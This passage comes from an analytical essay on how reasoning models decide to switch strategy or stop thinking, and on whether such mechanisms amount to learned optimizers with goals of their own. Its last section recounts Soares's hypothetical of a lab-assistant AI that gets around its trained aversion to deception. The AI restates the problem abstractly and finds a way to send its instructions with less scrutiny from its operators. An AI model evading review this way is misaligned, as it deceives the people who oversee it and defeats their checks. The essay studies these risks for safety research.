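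To find a direction for confidence, Cheng and colleagues followed each proposal with a sentence prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Steering a model towards high confidence just after a proposal lowered the chance of a backtracking word by 22 to 34 percentage points, and steering it towards low confidence raised the chance by 36 to 42 points. The researchers had fitted the direction to ratings, so it was not obvious that it would affect backtracking.

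Backtracking can change without much change in the model's stated rating. A second direction, fitted to the difference between final proposals and earlier ones, changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did. But it moved the stated rating by little more than half a point, while the confidence direction could lower it by three to five. In one of the models, the second direction mainly makes particular words more or less likely, such as "However" and the marker that ends the reasoning. It may act close to the model's output, after any assessment of the answer has had its effect.

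When steering began at a proposal partway through a run and continued from there, a push towards confidence shortened the remaining reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average, and a push towards doubt lengthened it by about 2,500. Neither had much effect on accuracy. Mild steering towards confidence from the start shortened runs by 8% to 20%, but one model's accuracy on competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Delaying the steering by 5,000 tokens brought accuracy back up to 79.2%. Doubt seems to be more useful early in a run, while the model is still choosing its approach.

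None of this shows that the models ordinarily use the direction to decide when to stop. If they did, they should tend to stop when their stated confidence is high, but they show only a weak tendency to do so. The rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within runs. The highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57, because each run has many proposals and only one of them is final.

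The strength of the confidence direction in the activations correlated with stopping in only two of the three models. On a test set with about as many final proposals as earlier ones, the correlation was 0.49 in one and 0.64 in the other, where the maximum possible was 0.87. It was zero in the third model, which had learned from demonstrations, even though steering worked well on it. In all three, a stronger confidence signal went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Some runs also end in resignation, with the model writing a phrase such as "Given how much time I have spent" and then giving an answer in which it expresses little confidence. High confidence therefore evidently isn't necessary to end a run, though it may be enough.

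### Do models switch too soon?

A model can recheck a settled answer too often and still abandon unfinished ideas too early. Wang and colleagues argue that abandoning ideas too early is common on hard problems. Across the models they examined, wrong answers had on average 225% more tokens and 418% more switches between lines of reasoning than right answers. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of reasoning that could have led to the right answer.

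The first comparison is confounded because hard problems cause both more switching and more mistakes. The 70% figure is meant to avoid this problem, but it depends on two other language models, which judged each line of reasoning after being shown the correct answer. Access to the answer could lead them to rate a vague idea as promising. In a test on 90 examples, the judges wrongly approved 18% of the bad ones. If a run contains six bad lines of reasoning and the judges' errors are independent, they will approve at least one about 70% of the time. Errors within a run probably aren't independent, which would lower that number, but many of the supposedly abandoned solutions could still be false positives.

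Suppressing switches gives better evidence of how they affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues lowered the model's score for words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning. Their penalty of 3 divides the odds of such a word by about 20, so a 20% chance drops to about 1.2%. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on a 30-problem competition rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. For the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the number of switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per run, but accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. A prompt telling DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly.

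*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested the penalty on four other models. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points, and the amount of reasoning hardly changed. But on the same 30-problem competition, one model's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 58.3%. This kind of penalty applies to good and bad switches alike, so it can help only if a model's bad switches outnumber its good ones by enough.

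*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore intervenes selectively. When the model switches, a separate network scores the abandoned line of reasoning. If the score is high, the system deletes the switch, returns to that line and inserts a sentence encouraging the model to continue with it. QwQ-32B's accuracy on a later edition of the competition rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose from 20.0% to 36.7%. So a separate network can often identify a bad switch from what the model has already written. But some of the gain may come from the encouraging sentence itself, which might help wherever it appeared.

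Peng and colleagues build the selection into training instead. They find the points where a model switches, take the line of reasoning just before each one, and make the model continue it with switching words suppressed. If this leads to the correct answer, the line was promising, and they train the model to prefer the direct continuation to what it originally wrote. If it doesn't, they discard the example. This tests an abandoned idea better than a judge's opinion does, because the model follows the idea through to an answer.

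Across four models, the training reduced the number of tokens by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4 points. It used only English math problems, but the two models tested on Chinese math also gave shorter and more accurate responses, so they had not just learned to avoid certain English words.

A model trained to persist might also persist with bad ideas. To test this, the researchers collected problems on which the original model had started with a wrong line of reasoning, and had the models continue from there. After persistence training, the models still failed on most of these problems but recovered more often than before. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 20.3%, and the larger one's from 23.5% to 26.6%.

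Better timing may not explain all of the improvement. The preferred continuations always reach the right answer and are usually much shorter than the originals, so the models are also learning to be correct and brief. Training the smaller model only to imitate the successful solutions saved about as many tokens as preference training. However, its accuracy on the 30-problem competition fell from 27.5% to 22.9% with imitation and rose from 27.5% to 30.8% with preference training. The model therefore seems to learn something from comparing persistence with switching at the same point that it does not learn from short examples alone.

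Long failed runs are weaker evidence of bad judgement than they appear. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on 400 visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts tended to be longer than their failed ones, while the reverse was true for models. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so the successful and failed attempts at a puzzle came from different models, and a weaker model might both write more and fail more. Continuing can also be the right decision when it will probably fail, if success is valuable enough.

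### Changing an answer without words

Some language models can change their answer within their activations, without writing "Wait", much as the Sokoban network drops a failed route. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons by passing its activations repeatedly through the same block of layers. Its designers trained it to give an answer after any number of passes, so the researchers could read its current answer at each of 30 steps.

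Cui and Ye gave a language model 260 multiple-choice questions. One was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally moved to "echinoderm". They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three steps and a different answer later led for at least three steps and was still ahead at the end. The model backtracked in 32% of cases. In 72% of the backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

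Accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked, and the new answer was correct 52% of the time. If the 34% is a relative difference, the model was right in about 39% of the other cases, so it was far from reliable with or without a backtrack. Cui and Ye attribute the higher accuracy to the revision, but the comparison shows only a correlation, and the questions that prompt a revision may differ from the rest. Measuring the effect of a revision would require blocking it and checking whether accuracy falls on the same questions.

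*SanSi* (2026) reports that another looped model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should stop. Its confidence keeps rising after its answer has settled, even when the answer is wrong, and its last passes correct about as many answers as they make wrong.

### Is confidence an estimate of what more thinking is worth?

An agent that follows Russell and Wefald's rule keeps thinking when it expects the improvement in its answer to outweigh the time used. This expected improvement is different from confidence, which is the chance that the present answer is right. Suppose that a correct answer earns 100 points and another minute of thought loses 5. One agent is only 30% confident but has run out of ideas, and another minute would raise its chance of being right to 32%. It would gain 2 points and lose 5, a net loss of 3, so it should stop. Another agent is 70% confident and can spend the minute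 on a simple check that would raise its chance to 90%. It would gain 20 points and lose 5, a net gain of 15, so it should continue. An agent that continued only while its confidence was below 50% would make the wrong choice in both cases.

In practice, a model's confidence in its answer is often related to the benefit of further reasoning. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, interrupted a reasoning model at many points, made it answer at once, and compared that answer with the one it eventually gave. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its interim answer. The average benefit of continuing fell sharply as confidence rose, but the model typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after first reaching a confidence of 0.95. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning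 Models via Confidence Dynamics*, report that an external stopping rule based on how confidence changes during a run can save 25% to 50% of tokens.

In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini and colleagues also trained models only to predict their own confidence partway through a run, with no reward for brevity. The four models they tested then wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, with no significant change in accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the confidence labels among the training examples, the reduction disappeared. This suggests that whatever represents confidence in these models also influences when they stop. But this influence could come from a simple threshold, like the homeostat's limit on how far a magnet may swing, without any estimate of what further reasoning would achieve.

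A confidence threshold is enough to explain some simpler decisions. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), a model could decline to answer, and a simple confidence threshold matched its choices in 91.6% of trials. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also finds that confidence affects whether a model declines to answer, but leaves open whether the same holds during long reasoning.

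To find out whether a model uses a confidence threshold or estimates the value of more thinking, researchers would have to vary how much more thinking helps while keeping the model's confidence the same. They would first need to measure that benefit. Han-yu Wang proposes giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly chosen token budgets and seeing how accuracy changes with the budget. Researchers could do this from many points within a run, then pick pairs of points where the model is equally confident but further reasoning helps much more at one than at the other. A model that estimates value would continue more often where reasoning helps more, while a model with a confidence threshold would be equally likely to continue at both points.

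That result alone wouldn't be conclusive, because training could have tied the switch to some cue that usually accompanies a useful next step, such as an unfinished check. A further test would vary the penalty for reasoning in a way the model never encountered in training. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and more reasoning would raise the probability of a correct answer by 0.1, for an expected gain of 1 point. The model should continue if the instructions say that this reasoning deducts half a point, and stop if they say it deducts 2 points. Its confidence in its current answer should be the same in both cases, which the researchers could verify, so a model that used a fixed confidence threshold would make the same decision both times.

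If the model did respond correctly, researchers could look in its activations for a direction that predicts the measured benefit after controlling for confidence. They could steer along that direction to test whether it can influence the decision. They could also remove it during ordinary runs to test whether the model relies on it. If so, the model should stop responding to the benefit.

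## When a strategy-switching mechanism is an optimizer

If a language model passed all of these tests, it would be weighing the benefit of more reasoning against the penalty for it. That would leave open whether the mechanism that does the weighing is an optimizer, and whether it could have a goal that differs from the model's. Researchers define "optimizer" in several ways, and some of the mechanisms described so far qualify under some definitions but not others.

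### Search by a represented score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do this, although the person who designed it did.

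Training is a search through possible network weights, and it usually produces a collection of useful rules. If it produces a network that also searches by a score, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", the opposite of "meta") and the score its mesa-objective. They warn that a mesa-optimizer is just a network that carries out a search, not a second agent inside the network. So a model's switching mechanism could be an optimizer without being a separate component.

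"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective that a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. Everything has one, even a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Inferring an objective from when an agent switches strategy therefore doesn't show that anything in the agent represents that objective.

Hubinger defended defining an optimizer by its internal workings in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A model that searches and one that follows rules can behave identically throughout training and then differently in new situations. Search also has a recognizable structure, so it is easier to ask how likely training is to produce it than how likely training is to produce something an observer would call an optimizer. But the worry behind the definition is that a system might competently pursue a harmful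 objective, and Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tests thousands of sets of network weights and outputs the best one, can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path, and every move counts.

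Demski's examples range from a bottle cap, through thermostats, plants and guided missiles, to chess programs. A missile may track its target with a simple model of the world but steer by formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller because each move is final, but it chooses its moves by searching. Only the chess program clearly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, though Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere earlier in this range.

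Metareasoning involves both selection and control. Examining a bad chess move does no harm to the game, so examining moves is selection. Choosing which move to examine next is control, because the program can't get the time back. Demski observes that the controller guiding a search has the goal of finding whatever the search is looking for quickly. The controller can also contain its own search. Some algorithms model how good the untested options are likely to be, and when each test takes a lot of time or other resources, it can be worth searching that model for the most informative option to test next.

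Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks. A network that has learned search looks through a model of the world for good actions, while one that has learned control steers towards a target, more like a thermostat. Learned control sounds less worrying because it doesn't involve planning around people's responses. But Demski pointed to networks trained on many different slot-machine problems. With its weights frozen after training, such a network still improves on a new set of machines by trying several and settling on the best. He thought it might have learned a learning algorithm. Critics replied that any good policy for this task must respond to what it has seen, just as a program that plays Pong must respond to where the ball is. Switching from trying machines to settling on one is a change of strategy, so the same dispute applies to any network that learns when to switch.

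### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They find the best prediction an observer could make by assuming that the mouse pursues cheese with some degree of competence. They then compare it with a coin toss:

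goal-directedness = average log-probability from the goal − average log-probability from chance = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value for a choice between two options. Any system scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

If the choice is between "persist" and "switch" instead of "left" and "right", and each is better half the time, an agent that chooses correctly 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The score is the same whether the agent calculates the value of each computation or uses a timer that happens to suit its problems. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score, so an agent that always switches at the wrong moment does too. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

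Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that behaviour often can't distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under a certain number of minutes. The same ambiguity matters when someone asks why an agent stopped thinking, because it may have aimed to settle a statement or to settle it quickly. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a model fits a system, not objective facts about the system.

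They raise the same problem for attempts to read goals from a network's activations. One attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), looks at a policy's internals but still relies on Dennett's view to define what it is looking for. That is a weakness if the aim is to discover how the agent works, but it matters less for only predicting when the agent will switch.

### Six mechanisms compared

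| Mechanism | Does it search by a score it represents? | Selection or control? | Does a goal predict its switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-of-computation calculator | Yes, among computations | Both: it selects a computation, and each one uses up time | Yes, even after the stakes change |
| Restart schedule | No | Neither, since it ignores progress | No better than the timetable does |
| Homeostat | Only on a generous reading | Control | It predicts recovery, but not which setting the machine keeps |
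| Learned plan token | Nobody has found such a score | Learned control, on present evidence | Partly, as when the agent looks for food because its supply is low |
| Sokoban network | Disputed | Some features of learned search | Usually, but not when a longer route wins |
| Confidence signal in a language model | Not by itself | Learned control, on present evidence | Weakly |

The calculator is an optimizer under all three views, but it isn't a learned one, because its designers wrote the search and the score.

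The homeostat is harder to classify. It tries its settings one after another and keeps the first that passes, which looks like a search with a two-valued score. However, it tests each setting by running it on the real magnets, and Hubinger and colleagues require the search to be internal. If the machine first tried each setting in a simulation of the magnets, the same pass-or-fail rule would come much closer to meeting their definition. Whether a mechanism counts as an optimizer can therefore depend on where its trials take place.

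Whether the Sokoban network counts as an optimizer depends on how much structure a score needs. Its rival routes compete, but only square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues allow a search to use incomplete plans and rough evaluations, so it is debatable whether this competition counts. They also checked whether the network benefits most from extra computation on levels where A*, a textbook search method, has to examine many positions. They found no correlation, which suggests that if the network does search, it searches differently from A*.

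The plan token and the confidence signal are outputs or inputs of a decision, and either could be part of a network that compares alternatives. But the available studies don't show a set of options with a score for each.

### Three senses of "its own goal"

Even where a mechanism is an optimizer, the claim that it has its own goal can mean three things.

The first condition is that the mechanism scores computations. The calculator does this, whereas the agent it serves ranks outcomes, such as a settled statement or a recovered patient. But the calculator's scores derive from the agent's ranking of outcomes.

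The second is that the mechanism still ranks computations, but by a score that no longer matches how much they would help the agent achieve its goal.

The third is that the mechanism scores states of the world. It would then favour some outcomes outside the agent's reasoning, and with enough ability to plan, it could act to bring them about. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that the ability to plan far ahead is the feature of a learned optimizer that most increases the chance of bad results. A mechanism that scores only computations has nothing to plan for beyond the agent's next few thoughts.

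### A controller that seems to prefer brevity

A separate goal in the second sense can come from a single wrong number. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and four successive thinking steps raise the chance of getting it by 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Designers train a controller with a penalty of 0.05 per step, then use it where the correct penalty is only 0.01.

| Step | Rise in the chance of success | Net gain at the training cost of 0.05 | Net gain at the true cost of 0.01 |
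|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

In training, the best policy is to stop after two steps, and the controller learns this. At the true cost, it should take all four steps, for a total net gain of 0.16, but it still stops after two and gets 0.12.

An observer who knows that the true penalty for each step of thinking is 0.01 could explain this as a preference for brevity and estimate its strength. Stopping after two steps makes sense if the total penalty per step is between 0.04 and 0.06, so the controller acts as if it had an extra dislike of thinking worth between 0.03 and 0.05 per step.

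The mechanism could stop after two steps without searching or planning. It might have learned to count to two, or it might estimate how much the next step would raise the chance of success and stop when that gain falls below a stored threshold of about 0.05. These two mechanisms would behave differently on a problem where four steps raised the chance of success by 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06. The counter would stop after two steps, while the threshold controller would take all four.

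Both controllers can only continue or stop, so stopping is the only way they can keep their runs short. An agent that valued short runs for their own sake might also pick easier problems, or discard information that would give it more to think about. Correcting one number would remove the controllers' apparent preference for short runs.

### An argument for a separate goal

The case for expecting more than a wrong number runs as follows:

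1. Varied environments reward agents that weigh strategies at run time.
2. Weighing options by a score is optimization.
3. Training fixes the score only on the cases it covers.
4. So a capable switcher may pursue a goal of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues' work supports all four steps, but it covers trained networks in general, not strategy switching. The argument is weaker when applied to switching.

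### Does variety reward weighing?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of the first premise. Training can put a total effort P into a network, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of options still open. It can spend this effort on tuned rules, but if there are N kinds of situation and each needs its own rules, each gets only P/N. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation arises. The effort that reaches each situation is then

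(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a search takes 300 of those bits to build and contributes 20 bits in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 100 bits for each, while the search and the remaining rules provide 70 + 20 = 90. With 100 kinds, rules alone provide 10 bits for each, and the combination provides 7 + 20 = 27. The search becomes worthwhile once N, the number of kinds of situation, exceeds 300/20 = 15.

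The model assumes that building a search takes the same effort however varied the environment is. But training also tends to favour simple solutions, which can favour search because a method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network is more likely to learn a search if it can store intermediate results, which a reasoning model can do in its written chain of thought.

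They point out that tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few rules are enough for perfect play. Deciding when to switch may be closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess. Mathematical problems vary without limit, but there may be a limited number of signs of being stuck, such as no new results for a while, a check that keeps failing, or the same idea recurring. Wen and colleagues' controller evidently relied on signs that different reasoning models share. If a dozen kinds of situation cover most decisions to switch, N is 12, and in the example above training should stick to rules even though solving the problems requires search.

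Time penalties also count against the premise. Hubinger and colleagues expect them to discourage learned optimizers, because training then does more of the optimization in advance, and designers often train meta-controllers with such a penalty. Cariani's point about triggers applies too, since a switcher that deliberates at length uses up the time it is supposed to save. Finally, gradual training can produce a search process only if partial versions of it already help, and they may not if its parts are useless separately.

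Varied training can also produce an unfamiliar kind of run-time adaptation. *From memories to maps* (2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on many small mazes. Every location in the test mazes had a code the network had never seen, so it had to learn the maze as it went. Its method fit neither of the two standard families, which store the values of actions or plan with a model, so a network that copes with variety isn't necessarily ranking plans.

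### How much optimization a switcher does

The second premise is close to true by definition. It matters because, as Hubinger argued on AXRP, the criterion a model uses to pick from a large space of options has a great deal of influence over the output, so it is very important whether people would endorse that criterion.

But that reason depends on the space being large, and many switchers have few options. Choosing between two actions takes one bit, and choosing the best of 1,000 plans takes about ten. Svegliato and colleagues' controller weighs options by a score, comparing a learned estimate for stopping with one for continuing. If it makes 20 such checks in a run, it can pick only one of 21 outcomes (stopping at one of the checks or at none), which takes about 4.4 bits and leaves little room for an unexpected plan.

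Dahal and colleagues' controller, by contrast, writes its own list of possible next steps and weighs them in words. It could in principle propose anything its language model can describe. So the premise applies more strongly to switching mechanisms that generate their own options than to those that choose from a short fixed list, however capable the agent is otherwise.

### What training leaves open

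Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the third premise with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in training, so the agent could learn either objective. If it learned to reach red things, it might ignore a blue door and go to a red object instead. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, likewise notes that a learned objective and the training objective have to agree only on the training data. In the cost-of-thinking example, the agent lost 0.05 for every step in training, so "take few steps" and "avoid waste" led to the same behavior.

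Hubinger and colleagues also explain that training might favour the wrong score even when the right one is available, because a stand-in for the real objective can save computation at run time. Humans care directly about pain, so a child avoids stubbing a toe without working out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Brevity could be a similar stand-in for a meta-controller, since counting tokens is much easier than estimating their value. A time penalty therefore makes a learned optimizer less likely to arise, but if one arises anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to have a simplified objective.

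The main objection is that the switcher may not have a separate score that training could get wrong. If it estimates how much further thinking would improve the outcome, it can measure the improvement by whatever the agent values, as Russell and Wefald's formula does. A network that already estimates how good outcomes are has no obvious need for a second estimate just for switching. The shared score could still be wrong, and the agent would then pursue the wrong outcome when choosing both what to do and what to think about. That would be a serious failure, but not a conflict between the switcher and the agent.

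The premise also doesn't imply that the score will be wrong outside training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it usually will be, because many scores fit the training data and only one of them is intended. This argument treats the possible scores as equally likely. On AXRP, Hubinger says that the outcome depends on the inductive biases of training, its built-in tendency to reach some solutions before others. Nobody has measured what those biases favour for switching.

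The first and third premises are also in tension, because more varied training makes it more useful to weigh strategies at run time but leaves fewer wrong scores in place. An agent trained with penalties of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 per step, and told the penalty each time, couldn't do well by always stopping after two steps. Varied training doesn't rule out wrong scores, since a complex environment also contains more possible proxies, but anyone who cites it to support the first premise has to accept that it weakens the third.

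### Rules that go wrong without a goal

The conclusion is only that a capable switcher *may* pursue its own goal. One point in favour of this conclusion is that, in a new situation, an optimizer with the wrong score would find new ways to achieve the wrong thing, whereas a bad rule might stop working.

But a wrong result in a new situation is poor evidence for a learned optimizer, because fixed rules can produce it too. In *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search*, Matthew Barnett imagines a lunar lander trained in settings where the landing pad is always red. It learns rules such as "if red ground is to the left, fire the thrusters so as to go left". When the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it flies competently to the crater. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives examples of trained systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, and its account doesn't depend on Hubinger and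 colleagues' assumptions about internal structure.

Barnett then makes the agent more capable. It recognizes which situation it is in and calls a matching subroutine, which might prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris. However powerfully the subroutines search, the agent still chooses among them with a list of if-then rules, and those rules are what go wrong. Barnett's agent switches strategies, and it shows that an agent can be a powerful optimizer at the object level even if its meta-controller is not an optimizer.

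Hubinger replied that following a list of rules is still optimization, with an objective that the rules determine. He also thought people could read such a list fairly easily. Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent an objective that this person maximizes, but it only restates the instructions.

This is partly a dispute about words, but it affects where researchers should look for a fault. If they assume that the agent has one well-defined objective, they could check the scores inside its subroutines, find nothing wrong, and miss a faulty rule for choosing among the subroutines. Hubinger was more concerned about an agent that thinks about how to think, with rules for choosing that depend on the results of its own optimization, perhaps through many layers. Such an agent's objective could be hard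 to disentangle.

They also differ over how capable a system can be without search. Hubinger suspects that only optimization gives a system abilities robust enough to make it a serious risk, though he is uncertain. *Consequentialist Models as a Superset of Mesaoptimizers* argues that a system can steer the world towards a target without explicit search, and that some systems like this may remain competent in new situations. If that is right, a switching mechanism could be both capable and badly wrong without meeting the strict definition of an optimizer.

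The argument also changes the meaning of "goal" partway through. Its first two premises are about scores over computations, and the third is about how such a score could differ from what the agent wants. Nothing in the argument turns a score over computations into a score over states of the world. That step requires a reason for training to reward a switcher that cares, independently of the agent, about outcomes beyond the agent's thinking. No one has identified such a reason for a switcher that is rewarded only through the agent's results.

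### Evidence for a learned optimizer at the meta level

It isn't enough to show that a network could contain an optimizer. *No Convincing Evidence for Gradient Descent in Activation Space* mentions a study in which researchers chose transformer weights by hand that carry out correct logical inference. When they trained such networks instead, training didn't find those weights. Good timing isn't enough either, since a rule can produce it. To show that a network chooses its strategies by searching, researchers would need to find that:

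- before a switch, the activations represent at least two strategies the agent could follow;
- each strategy has its own value, and the agent picks the one with the highest value, even on problems unlike those in training;
- changing the value of one strategy, while leaving the rest of its representation alone, changes the choice;
- when a new strategy becomes available, the network gives it a value and adopts it if that value is highest.

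The last finding would rule out a fixed list of triggers, because such a list has no entry for a method that didn't exist when training ended. The Sokoban network meets the first condition for routes, but nobody has shown that it meets the second.

A network could meet all four conditions and still have no separate goal. To test for one in the second sense, researchers could change what the agent gains from success. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points for solving one problem or 6 for another, and each further minute of thought is equally likely to solve either. It should work on the first. If the instructions cut the first reward to 3, the values that drive switching should fall along with the agent's own estimate of the outcome, and the agent should move to the second problem. If the estimate falls but the switching values don't, researchers would have to check whether those values follow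 some other objective or are merely out of date, like the house seller's $15,000.

A goal in the third sense should affect more than the timing of thought. To test for a goal of brevity, researchers could let the agent trade a hard problem for an easy one, refuse a larger time budget, or delete notes that would prompt more work. An agent that valued short runs as an outcome would use whichever of these options was available, even if this made it less successful, and its activations should contain a prediction of run length that its plans depend on. Wen and colleagues' controller couldn't show this pattern, whatever its weights represent, because it can only issue four instructions. The test needs an agent whose switching mechanism can also influence its actions in the world.

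## Whether general problem-solving overrides trained limits

Nate Soares argued in the March 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness* that an agent can get around a limit its designers trained into it even if no part of the agent has a goal of its own. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who thought that training an AI not to deceive people had a decent chance of working. His broader worry, which deception illustrates, is that an agent will use its methods for getting unstuck to get around trained limits, as it would with any other obstacle.

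### The aversion as an obstacle

In Soares's story, an AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Training has given it an aversion to deception, which stops any line of thought the AI recognizes as leading to deception, including thoughts about how the operators review its work.

The AI notices that longer instructions bring longer delays. The delays come from the operators reading the instructions, but the AI can't think about that. Its next set of instructions is the longest yet, and it extends the trend to estimate a more than 1% chance that the laboratory will be unavailable for 200 years. The designers kept interrupted runs out of its training, so it has no memory of a rejected request as an ordinary event. It starts to investigate the delay as it would a slow computer.

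The investigation stalls whenever it gets close to the operators. The part of the AI that monitors its reasoning treats the stalling as a fault and tries a method that has solved many other problems. It restates the problem in abstract form and searches for a solution there. The aversion has never been applied to such descriptions, so it isn't triggered. The AI finds a way to send the instructions that attracts less scrutiny. When it translates this solution back into ordinary terms, it finds that it already had all the necessary knowledge, and it begins to look into why it can't think normally about certain topics.

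The argument behind the story has these steps:

1. For some of the agent's tasks, deceiving its operators really would help it succeed.
2. Training gives the agent an aversion to thoughts that it recognizes as deceptive.
3. Training also gives it general habits that help with almost any task, such as investigating delays and restating a problem that has stalled.
4. The aversion works only on the forms of thought that training covered, while the general habits can express the same plan in other forms.
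5. Designers can't remove those habits without removing much of the agent's ability.
6. A capable agent is therefore likely to arrive at a deceptive plan sooner or later, even though none of the steps towards it looked deceptive.

Soares calls his story unlikely and far too specific. He expects real AI systems to reason in stranger ways, but says they must organize their reasoning somehow, and that any other arrangement would also have gaps. His argument is therefore hard to refute by closing particular gaps. Mark Xu, a researcher who read a draft, asked why the AI would escape its aversion through an abstract search rather than something more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question, and it matters because designers are more likely to have covered the mundane routes in training.

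He sees two possible solutions. Designers could build an AI for which deception really wouldn't help, so that it could consider the question freely and conclude that it shouldn't deceive anyone. Or they could ensure that it never combines its habits in a way that leads to deception, which he thinks would require understanding its reasoning far better than people expect. Success with weak systems would be little evidence that the second approach works, because they have few ways to restate a problem.

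### How much the aversion can recognize

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. The aversion resembles the triggers Cariani discusses, which take little computation and must sometimes miss what full deliberation would catch. Suppose the aversion detects a deceptive plan in 99% of the forms the plan could take, and that its misses are independent. An agent that happens to consider one form has a 1% chance of getting past the aversion, while an agent that tries 100 forms has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets past it.

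One commenter on the essay proposed an aversion that also covers searching for workarounds. An AI with this aversion would reject the plan "find something that works like deception but doesn't count as deception" as itself deceptive. It might still stumble on a workaround, but it wouldn't be looking for one, so it would try fewer restatements of the problem. But the commenter added that a more capable AI restates problems all the time for innocent reasons, and each restatement tests the aversion again. A possible remedy is to have the AI translate every plan back into ordinary terms and examine it from several angles before acting.

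That remedy would have stopped the plan in Soares's story, because the AI did translate its solution back. But the AI needs a reason to keep checking when the checks slow it down.

### Wanting to be honest

Steven Byrnes, replying to Soares in the comments, thinks the AI in the story was bound to fail because it applies its intelligence to only one side of the conflict. It wants the laboratory work to succeed, and reasons and plans accordingly, but it has no comparable desire to be honest. If it wanted both, and endorsed both desires on reflection, it would use its ingenuity for both. It would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead the operators, and treat finding one as a success.

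Two such desires would often conflict, and a more capable agent might resolve the conflict by discarding one of them. Byrnes replies that this isn't inevitable, and gives the example of an agent with the utility function

U = log(A) + log(B)

Here A can stand for progress on the task and B for honesty. Suppose each grows in proportion to the hours the agent spends on it, and the agent has ten hours. It does best by spending five on each, since log 5 + log 5 = log 25, while nine hours and one hour give only log 9. If the agent becomes ten times as productive at the task, U rises by log 10 whatever the split, so five and five is still best. The agent also has no reason to rewrite itself to care only about the task, because it would then spend no time on honesty and B would fall to zero, which is infinitely bad under its present utility function.

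The example shows that two competing desires can stay in balance. It doesn't make honesty a firm limit, because the agent is in effect maximizing the product of its progress and its honesty. If a lie would triple its progress and halve its honesty, that product would rise by half and the agent would lie. A designer who wants an AI that never deceives its operators needs a stricter constraint than a balance between desires.

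### Whether training can produce the desire

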